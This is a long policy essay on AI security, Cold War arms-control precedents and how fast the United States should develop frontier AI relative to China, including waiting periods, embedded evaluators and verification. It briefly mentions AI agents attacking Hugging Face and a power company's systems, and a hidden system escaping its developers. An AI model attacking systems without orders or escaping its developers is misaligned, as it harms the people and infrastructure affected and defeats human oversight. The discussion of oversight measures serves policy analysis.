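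A rough calculation shows how much of a research slowdown better security might justify. Suppose tighter security lengthens the time China needs to copy a model from one month to six, but slows American research by 10%. The United States then loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. If China keeps its own pace, these losses would cancel the five-month gain in a little over four years. If security slowed research by 40%, they would cancel it in about a year.

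The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong security was expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the price. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most from intelligence agencies thought them essential.

Secrecy rules that keep out spies can also keep out people who check whether a model is safe. Outside testers need access to models and records, and staff who notice a danger need to be able to report it. METR could investigate OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack because it had such access. Anthropic's redactions, however, prevent the public from checking much of METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. The problem would be worse at level 5. A company might run its most powerful model entirely in-house, and legislators might not know enough about the model to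 debate it.

A government can reduce this conflict by deciding separately what to hide and from whom:

| Information | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Weights | As few people as possible, with outside testers working on the company's premises |
| Training methods | Vetted inspectors, under strict limits on copying |
| Results of safety tests, and how long testing took | The public, without details that would help an attacker |
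| Serious incidents | The government at once, and the public soon afterwards |
| Employees' safety concerns | An independent body with permission to see secret material |

Publishing test results would still reveal something to rivals, as the release of o1 did. But a rival learns much less from hearing that a model failed a safety test than from getting the model, and voters can't judge a strategy without knowing what it has produced.

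### Rating the strategy

| Question | Protecting models | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it advance frontier capability? | No, and strict measures slow it | Developers who go faster because their lead is now safer |
| Does it shorten testing? | No, but it may shut out independent testers | Guaranteed access for vetted outsiders |
| Does it put unreliable systems where errors kill? | Not directly | Secretly altered answers that reach ordinary customers |
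| Does it make the rival more fearful? | Somewhat, since secrecy can look like preparation for a race | Published test results, and an explanation of what the secrecy protects |
| Can it be reversed? | Mostly, but a stolen model can't be recovered | Waiting too long, since the strictest measures take years to prepare |

The fourth answer is the most uncertain. Protecting models from theft threatens China less directly than cutting off its chips. But if Washington restricted American researchers' travel, Beijing might see that as a warning sign, just as Americans did with China's travel restrictions. A rival that can no longer keep up by copying also has more reason to fear being left behind, and perhaps to consider sabotage.

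Supporters of racing can endorse security because a lead is no use if China can steal it. Opponents can endorse it because a country can slow down more safely when rivals can't steal its best model. Security also keeps dangerous models away from thieves who would remove their safeguards.

Supporters and opponents of racing are likely to disagree once security slows research. A racing country, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it, would try to avoid such delays, so it could accept security level 3 but perhaps not level 5. Harjas argues that it makes no sense to let American companies push the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states. If China can copy American models within a month, finishing the next one six months early also gives it to China six months early, even if, as a supporter of racing might reply, China would build the same model anyway.

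## What Cold War rivals gave up while still competing

A country that slows down at the frontier leaves something powerful unbuilt while a rival may be building it. The United States and the Soviet Union did this several times during the Cold War while remaining bitter rivals. They gave up particular weapons and kinds of testing, but never gave up nuclear weapons altogether. They also built the hydrogen bomb and the multiple-warhead missile, which some of their own advisers had wanted to stop.

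### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. A secret summary from that October by the National Security Council staff shows the reasoning. Biological weapons were cheap, and a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but they were unreliable and hard to control. Retaliating with them would take too long, and in an all-out war they would add little to nuclear weapons. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported keeping only defensive research.

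Domestic politics also favored ending the biological weapons program. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, describes an administration anxious to answer public criticism, which the Vietnam War had intensified. The biologist Matthew Meselson, a former Harvard colleague of Henry Kissinger, gave Kissinger studies arguing that the weapons were dangerous and of little use.

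Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that the US biological weapons programme had finally succeeded, after 25 years of effort, when Nixon ended it. But nuclear weapons already did the same job. The same policy review also covered chemical weapons, which did have a use on the battlefield. If the enemy used gas, American gas would force its troops to fight in masks and heavy clothing too. Nixon ruled out using lethal chemical weapons first but kept a stockpile, which then held about 30,000 tons. The president and his critics were the same in both cases, so the difference in military value probably explains much of the difference in outcome.

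Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Nixon (1969) had supported the British draft but wanted to ensure it included "necessary safeguards". The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has very few. It provides for no inspectors, and a country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

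The Soviet Union signed the Convention and secretly expanded its programme. *Biopreparat* (Chas, 2022) describes a hidden network of laboratories and factories that developed virulent smallpox as a weapon and mass-produced it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The full extent of the programme emerged only after two senior insiders defected, the first in 1989, 17 years after the signing. In 1969 the National Security Council's staff had written that no country was known to consider biological weapons important to its security. That assessment was a poor guide partly because, as the staff also wrote, intelligence on the subject was "necessarily very limited".

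Wampler thinks suspicion of the United States was probably one motive for the Soviet biological weapons programme. The CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents, including 100 grams of anthrax, in breach of Nixon's ban. But this became public only in 1975, and *Biopreparat* dates the modern Soviet programme to 1971, so the revelation can't have started it. American defensive research may have caused more suspicion, because Nixon's order let researchers study offensive uses where defence required it.

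The United States kept its restraint despite the Soviet cheating because that had never depended on the Soviets doing the same. It could still deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The Convention remains weak. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring, because it doubted that anyone could verify compliance and worried about exposing defensive research and companies' secrets.

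### Missile defence and multiple warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which began in 1969, are another useful comparison because the same governments banned one destabilising system and allowed another.

The United States and the Soviet Union banned nationwide missile defence. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might strike first and hope to stop whatever the enemy had left. Its rival would then build more missiles to get through, which was usually cheaper than building more interceptors. When the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for limits in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that defences save lives while missiles kill people, but the Soviet Union agreed to the ban within five years.

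American support for missile defence was also shaky. Minutes of a March 1969 meeting record Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard calling it a "complex problem" with "no simple rationale or basis for going ahead" (National Security Council, 1969). Nixon went ahead anyway, and that August his vice president saved the system by breaking a tied Senate vote.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one site each. Even if all 100 interceptors worked perfectly, they couldn't stop 1,000 warheads. The United States opened its site in North Dakota and shut it down within months, while the Soviet Union kept one around Moscow. Each side checked the other by satellite, and the treaty forbade interfering with this. Missile defences need huge radars that take years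 to build, so cheating was hard to hide. American satellites found an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and tore the radar down.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept competing in offensive weapons. During the 1970s the United States roughly doubled its strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about tripled its own. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, until George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 to build defences against countries such as North Korea. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, and the two sides no longer shared the belief that defences were more dangerous than useful.

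The negotiators failed to stop multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires its whole force destroys 500 missiles and has none left. If every missile carries three, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 with 667 missiles and keep 333. Both sides know that this makes shooting first look more sensible.

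The United States had been flight-testing MIRVs for over a year when the talks opened. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend deployment. That month American negotiators proposed banning testing and deployment, but on the condition of inspections on Soviet soil, which the Soviets were sure to refuse. The Soviets, who had not yet tested MIRVs, proposed banning production and deployment but allowing testing. Each proposal favored the country that made it. The United States deployed its first MIRVs in June 1970, and the Soviet Union followed within about five years, putting more warheads on much larger missiles. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

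Missile defences worked poorly and were easy to see. MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, worked well and were hidden inside the nose cone, so satellites could count the missiles but not the warheads. A ban on flight tests would have been fairly easy to monitor, but only before the tests had succeeded.

### Tests, orbits and Project Pluto

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Many people feared fallout, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had wanted to ban all tests, but outsiders could confuse a small underground explosion with an earthquake. Washington asked for seven inspections a year and Moscow offered three, so they left underground tests out of the treaty.

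Nuclear tests in the atmosphere were easy to detect because they released radioactive material that aircraft could collect far away. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never carried out another after signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, although gases sometimes leaked from underground tests. The arms race continued, and the United States conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. France and China didn't sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

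The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little by accepting the ban, because a bomb in orbit is over its target only some of the time, and missiles on the ground were cheaper and more accurate. Compliance was hard to check, since nobody could look inside a satellite. The Soviet Union deployed a missile that could fly part of the way around the Earth before dropping its warhead, but the United States chose not to call this a violation because the warhead wouldn't complete an orbit. No country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit, though the United States said in 2024 that Russia was developing one to attack satellites.

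The United States dropped Project Pluto without any treaty. Pluto was a nuclear-powered cruise missile meant to fly just above the treetops at three times the speed of sound, dropping hydrogen bombs and leaving radiation behind. Engineers ran its engine at full power in May 1964, and the Pentagon cancelled the project six weeks later. Ballistic missiles could already do the job, and nobody had a safe place to test Pluto in flight. Some officials also feared it would provoke the Soviet Union into building its own.

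The United States had promised nothing, so nobody had to check its compliance. It kept to its decision, but that could not restrain Moscow indefinitely. In 2018 Vladimir Putin announced a Russian nuclear-powered cruise missile and presented it as a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. In 2025 Russia announced that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in a test.

### The hydrogen bomb

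The hydrogen bomb is the strongest counterexample to the idea that good advice is enough to stop a country from building a dangerous weapon. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, whether to build a far more powerful weapon. The committee unanimously opposed a crash programme. Six members wrote that such a bomb should never be produced, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They argued that outsiders could probably detect a test, and that the United States could use its atomic bombs to punish anyone who broke the pledge.

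The proposal was serious because it offered a way to check compliance and the United States had a substitute for the hydrogen bomb. In 1952 the country tested an ordinary atomic bomb with a yield of 500 kilotons, more than 30 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

In January 1950, Harry Truman rejected the advice not to develop the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs and influential members of Congress wanted the weapon, and almost the whole debate was secret, so the public couldn't object. In the final meeting, which lasted about seven minutes, Truman asked whether the Russians could build it. His advisers said they could, so he decided to go ahead. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a cruder one nine months later and a fully modern design in 1955. The American lead was therefore three years at most, and it didn't let Washington dominate Moscow.

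Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that American restraint would have been safe, because the United States could have caught up soon after any Soviet test. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, thought Stalin would have seen such restraint as a trick or as stupidity. Both could be right, since the Soviet Union might have gone ahead and the United States might still have lost very little by letting it go first.

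Lee DuBridge, one of the six members who opposed the bomb, was more successful in opposing biological weapons twenty years later. As Nixon's science adviser, he urged Kissinger in October 1969 to end the biological weapons programme and destroy the stockpiles, according to Wampler.

### Which conditions mattered

| Case | Military value | Could the rival detect cheating? | Substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
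| Biological weapons | Low for a nuclear power | Hardly | Nuclear weapons | United States stopped, Soviet Union cheated |
| Missile defence | Doubtful against a large attack | Yes, by satellite | More missiles | Limits lasted 30 years |
| Tests in the atmosphere | Moderate | Yes, from fallout | Underground tests | Ban has held among its signatories |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Low | Only partly | Missiles on the ground | Ban seems to have held so far |
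| Project Pluto | Low once ballistic missiles worked | No promise to check | Ballistic missiles | United States stopped, Russia later built its own |
| Hydrogen bomb | High, in Truman's view | Yes, once a rival tested it | Very large atomic bombs | Both built it |
| Multiple warheads | High | Yes, but only before testing was complete | More missiles with one warhead | Both built them |

Military value fits the outcomes best. The superpowers gave up weapons that added little to what they had and built the two that seemed to add a lot, though York later argued that the hydrogen bomb hadn't been worth rushing to build.

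Having substitutes for a weapon and an easy way to check compliance helped rivals give it up, but didn't guarantee that they would. Truman built the hydrogen bomb even though both conditions were met. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons despite weak checking, but the Convention then had no way to expose a huge violation. Checking therefore seems to affect whether a deal lasts more than whether governments sign one.

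Shared fear mattered in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in the ABM talks, but it was missing in 1950. It wasn't essential, though, because the Pentagon dropped Pluto mainly out of self-interest. Domestic politics mattered when the public knew enough to object. Protest helped end atmospheric tests and the American biological programme, but few Americans knew what Oppenheimer's committee had advised.

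Seven hand-picked cases aren't enough to separate the effects of the five conditions with any confidence. The comparisons of biological with chemical weapons and of missile defence with MIRVs are stronger evidence than the rest. Each was made within a single negotiation or review, so the leaders and the rivalry were the same.

### How AGI compares

The superpowers were most willing to give up weapons from which they expected little value, and AGI fits that condition badly. A state that controlled AGI could use it in every industry as well as in war, whereas anthrax bombs had no industrial use. In expected value, AGI looks more like the hydrogen bomb than like anything the superpowers gave up.

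AGI's value to a government depends on whether it can be controlled. The National Security Council complained that biological weapons were "relatively uncontrollable" and "relatively unreliable", and a government might say the same of an AGI that its developers couldn't align. If leaders came to believe this, they would expect much less value from building one. But developers would find every model short of AGI useful, so they would keep getting closer to it.

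The legal scholar Matthijs Maas similarly observes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint came more easily when a technology needed long development with no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution owned it, or when the public disliked it. These features are weaker or missing in AI. Nixon could close an army programme with an order, but AI developers have shareholders, customers and offices in many countries. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

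Software is also hard to count. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and finds that verification is one of their main themes. Some of the researchers hope to check chips and data centres instead, which, like the radars covered by the ABM Treaty, seem harder to hide than vials of smallpox. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so this advantage could fade.

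Slow detection of cheating would also matter more with AI than it did in the Cold War. The United States took more than 17 years to learn the full extent of the Soviet biological programme and survived the delay. With an American lead in AI of about six months, a Chinese project that stayed hidden for a year could overturn that lead. How bad that would be depends on whether AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage. If James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, the United States could tolerate some Chinese cheating, as it could tolerate Soviet smallpox weapons, because it could still deter an attack. But nuclear weapons wouldn't help if the hidden system escaped from its developers.

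Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it also shows what to avoid. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, the United States offered to hand atomic energy to an international agency with a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same study notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. Both sides' proposals on MIRVs repeated the mistake of 1946. China would probably reject an American offer that froze it in second place.

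The history of the bomb is also a reason not to count on secrecy. Hatz cites Toby Ord's work on how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, a leading AI project would have rivals close behind it, and so couldn't leave its safety work until the last moment.

Hatz also reports a common objection that the world agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima but doesn't agree about the danger of AI. That contrast seems exaggerated. In *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a 2026 journal paper, Matthew Rendall writes that people disagreed in 1945 too. Truman was only half persuaded that atomic energy needed international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

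### Forgotten successes and lasting failures

Maas suspects that people underestimate how often states showed restraint, although a sceptic could say that the known cases were picked because they succeeded. People remember the weapons that states built better than the ones they dropped, and historians may assume that an abandoned weapon could never have worked. Maas's examples of abandoned weapons include radiological "death dust", weather control in Vietnam and a bomb planned by Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered.

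Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint. They show that restraint is possible, but how common it is depends on how many risky technologies states seriously considered. If they considered 200, they held back on 80%, but if they considered 5,000, they held back on about 3%. Some cases look more like the failure of a weak technology than restraint. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol ones partly because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries may explain it better. In *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint, and lessons for AI*, Maas calls the work an initial primer and doesn't yet recommend restraint as a strategy.

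The list shows that states do not always build whatever might give them an edge, but it is much weaker evidence that they would give up something as valuable as AGI.

Rendall is gloomier, because governments never managed to give up the bomb itself. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies, alliances and careers depended on it. Nuclear deterrence also makes major war rarer but far worse, so each generation enjoys most of the benefit and leaves much of the risk to later ones. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, a president who serves eight years faces a risk of about 8%, which may seem tolerable, but the risk over a century is 63%.

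AI development might become locked in similarly if each new model brings large profits and only a small chance of disaster. Rendall quotes a comparison by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung multiplies their money by five, except the top one, which kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. A company that cares mostly about the next few years will usually climb another rung.

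Rendall doubts that the danger from AI would end once someone solved alignment, which is one possible reason to treat AI differently from the Cold War. Alignment may be a long struggle, more like curing all disease than curing polio, and a solution might not last.

According to the political scientist Florian Rabitz, governments at first struggle to agree on strong rules for a new technology because they are too unsure what it will do. Agreement later becomes easier in principle, but by then economies and institutions have grown around the technology. The best time to agree is probably when the danger is clear enough to frighten both sides but neither has yet made the capability work. For MIRVs, that time had passed by August 1968, when the first American flight test succeeded, more than a year before negotiations began.

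## How fast to go at the frontier, and what to settle with China

A state that decides not to race to AGI still has to choose how fast to develop frontier AI. One option is pacing, which means deliberately limiting the rate at which capabilities advance without halting development. How much the United States can slow down depends on how far ahead of China it is, how much of that lead it is willing to give up, and whether Beijing would slow down too.

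### A lead as time to spend

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted to go fast, gave the best-known early version of this idea in *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a two-year lead instead of a two-month one could make all the difference, because two months would leave no margin for safety. On this view, a country should build up a lead early and use part of it to work on alignment once AI begins to automate its own development. The plan works only if leaders are willing to use the lead this way, which could mean accepting a six-month delay after years of saying that every month counts against China.

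Dario Amodei thinks the time has come. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and signs that AI was speeding up its own development, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR roughly the access its employees have, so that they can watch how a model is trained as well as test the finished product. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are the precedent.
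2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei doesn't insist on the order of the steps, but the rest of the plan depends on the evaluators, since without them nobody could tell whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down.

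A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), followed on 30 November. It outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit speed. The main speed limit is a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its future models. For example, a company that finished a model on 1 January might sell it in February but would have to keep using the old one for its own AI research until March or April. The wait would slow the use of AI to build better AI, and would give evaluators time to find problems in a model before they affected the next generation.

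Many people in the industry want something similar. Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed a letter asking the government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". These people work for the companies they want to slow down, which makes them more believable than a competitor who wants only the others to slow, but it doesn't show that their employers will act.

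### How long a lead lasts

David Sacks and Dan Wang estimate that the best American models are six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, calculated that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

All these figures compare models that people outside the companies can use. If American companies keep a new model to themselves for three months and Chinese companies for one, the real gap is two months wider than it looks. The gap could also be narrower than it looks if Chinese companies hold their models back longer, and Washington knows much less about their unreleased models than about American ones.

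Suppose the United States is L months ahead and both countries normally advance at the same speed. If the United States slows by a fraction s, it loses s months of its lead every month, so the lead lasts L / s months.

| American pace | A 4-month lead lasts | A 7-month lead lasts | A 14-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of normal | 16 months | 28 months | 56 months |
| Half of normal | 8 months | 14 months | 28 months |
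| Complete stop | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |

The United States can spread a slowdown out or take it all at once, but the total delay can't exceed its lead without putting it behind China. With a seven-month lead, it could go at half speed for 14 months and make seven months of progress, or stop for seven months and make none. Either way, it would end up level with China and seven months behind where it would otherwise have been.

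No sensible government would use up its whole lead. If it keeps two months in reserve, a seven-month lead leaves five months to use, or two if the true lead is only four months. The reserve should probably be larger when AI is speeding up its own development, because a country that falls a few months behind at that stage could be far behind in capability.

Two things could make the American lead last longer. China learns from American models, so an American slowdown should slow China somewhat as well. If a share c of the slowdown passes through to China, the United States could delay for L / (1 − c) before China caught up, rather than for L, the length of its lead. If c is 50%, a seven-month lead allows a fourteen-month delay. Nobody has measured c, and it must shrink as China catches up and has less left to copy. China may also advance more slowly for other reasons, such as having fewer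 chips. If it advanced at only 80% of the normal American pace, the United States could slow down by 20% indefinitely and keep its full lead.

These sums show which proposals America could adopt alone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled several of them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the median delays, with wide uncertainty around each:

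| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The first row is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, but a country with a seven-month lead and a two-month reserve could still just about absorb the delay. The 14-day version, which Anthropic has promised to try as an experiment, would use little of that lead. Lifland estimates that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continues, so it would use almost none of the lead but also add hardly any safety.

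### Three views of how much time is needed

| | Extra time that safety needs | What to do about China |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and others | None that is worth falling behind for | Stay ahead |
| Amodei | A year or two | Slow down with other democracies, keep chips from China, and seek a deal |
| AI Futures Project | Many years | Pause AI research now and seek a deal. If that fails, go as slowly as possible without losing |

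Donald Trump and Mike Johnson think that slowing down would give China the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against cyberattacks that use "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Whether a slowdown would lose the United States its lead depends on how much it slows and for how long. Going a quarter slower for a year would shrink a seven-month lead to four months. A stronger concern is that the country might be unable to speed up again. Investors could leave, and a temporary rule could outlast its purpose. Anthropic, for example, needs fast revenue growth to pay for the computing power it has ordered. These risks are a good reason to put an end date on any slowdown.

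Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer to worries about China as being that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei therefore supports the three export-control bills before Congress. The arithmetic suggests that the US lead is long enough to allow a waiting period of a few months.

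A seven-month lead isn't enough on its own to provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Even if the US used up the whole lead, it could slow down by a year without falling behind only if that also delayed China by about five months (42% of the slowdown). For two years, China's delay would have to be about 17 months (71%). Otherwise the time has to come from a longer lead or from an agreement. Global coordination is the last and vaguest of Amodei's steps, yet his estimate of the time needed seems to depend on it.

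Lifland makes a similar complaint, and doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research. If the work takes many years, no plausible American lead will be long enough. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that it is serious, and then to try very hard for a deal. America would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go at the slowest pace that avoided losing while trying to slow China down.

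This plan's weakness is that diplomacy is slow. The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks lasted 30 months, more than four times as long as the American lead. If the United States paused throughout such talks, it would have nothing left to offer, and China would have good reason to stall. A fixed pause of perhaps two months, which the United States would extend only if China matched it, would send much the same signal with a delay the country could tolerate.

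Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how hard alignment is, and the rivalry with China doesn't affect that. A government that can't tell who is right could start with the waiting period, which both support. If evaluators kept finding serious problems late in the 90 days, that would be evidence for Lifland's view.

Anthropic wants to lead so that other companies will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz's more basic criticism is that by staying at the front, Anthropic also pushes them to go faster. This criticism applies less if Anthropic keeps its promise to slow down, because such a promise matters more from the company that would otherwise set the pace.

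### What companies may agree, and what the government can order

American companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay better products looks a lot like one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. Concern for safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument from a professional society of engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price because it said cheap engineering would be dangerous. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so a company with tens of billions of dollars in sales could owe a very large sum.

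Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Companies have several ways round the problem:

- Each company can slow down on its own decision, as Anthropic has offered to, though it then bears the cost alone.
- They can share safety research and, with more care, develop common tests.
- They can jointly ask Congress for a law that binds them all, because lobbying is protected even when competitors do it together.
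- The government can sponsor an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives those who take part a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies.

A law would be the cleanest solution, because it would also cover companies that would never volunteer. Section 708 might be quicker, but officials would have to argue that slower AI development serves national defence.

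The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. In late September 2026, the president and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei is more favorable, saying the accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. But a voluntary accord gives nobody the power to delay a model.

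The government has some ways to delay releases, though Congress designed none of them for that purpose. No federal law sets up general licensing of AI models, but export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before foreigners can access a technology, even if they work for an American company in California. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. A developer with customers and engineers from many countries might then have to withdraw its model altogether. The government is also a large customer and can refuse to buy.

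Export controls are a clumsy way to pace AI. They restrict who gets access to a model, which has little to do with whether anyone can control the model, and officials can impose them without a public explanation. They also might not stop a team of American citizens from using the model to build its successor, which is what a waiting period is meant to delay. Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as releases, through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but doubts the procedure would avoid contested judgements, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risk well. Partly because of this, the AI Futures Project prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research, since inspectors can count compute more easily than they can agree on whether a model is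 safe.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. At the White House in September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it wasn't clear what kind of incident would justify using it.

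The two governments use different names for their AI dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to use the new term. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", in a statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The name hardly matters, but a treaty limiting "superintelligence" would require both governments to agree on what that word means.

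In early November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 17 November, two days before the next summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

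The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, which would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, but mentions no military commitment. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

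As of early December, neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, although both had promised one for November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Nothing they have agreed to so far limits how fast either country develops AI.

The incident channel could still be valuable if the two sides agree on how it works. Suppose a swarm of American agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face got into a Chinese power company's computers during a test. Beijing would have to decide within hours whether it was under attack. A call explaining the mistake, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might prevent retaliation. The two governments could agree to report at least three kinds of event: an AI system attacking the other country's computers without orders, criminals stealing a dangerous model, and an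 AI error that might make military forces look as if they were preparing to strike.

Someone also has to answer when the other side calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, according to the Pentagon. Monthly test calls and named officials on duty would make an unanswered call less likely, and would cost almost nothing.

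Harder subjects come after that, in roughly this order: shared tests for loss of control, a ban on letting AI build its successors without human involvement, a matching waiting period, and finally limits on compute for AI research. China has a reason to resist the compute limits if they would freeze the American lead. Beijing would more easily accept a deal that let Chinese companies catch up to an agreed ceiling, with both countries then staying below it. But the United States would be deliberately giving up its lead, so Washington would want very good evidence that China was keeping its side of the deal.

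### Checking a limit on training

A government can't see an algorithm from a satellite, so most proposals for verification start from chips and the buildings that hold them.

| Method | How it works | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Inspectors track advanced chips from the factory to declared data centres | Smuggled chips and old stockpiles |
| Looking for hidden sites | Satellites and spies look for unusual power use, cooling and construction | Small sites, or sites inside ordinary data centres |
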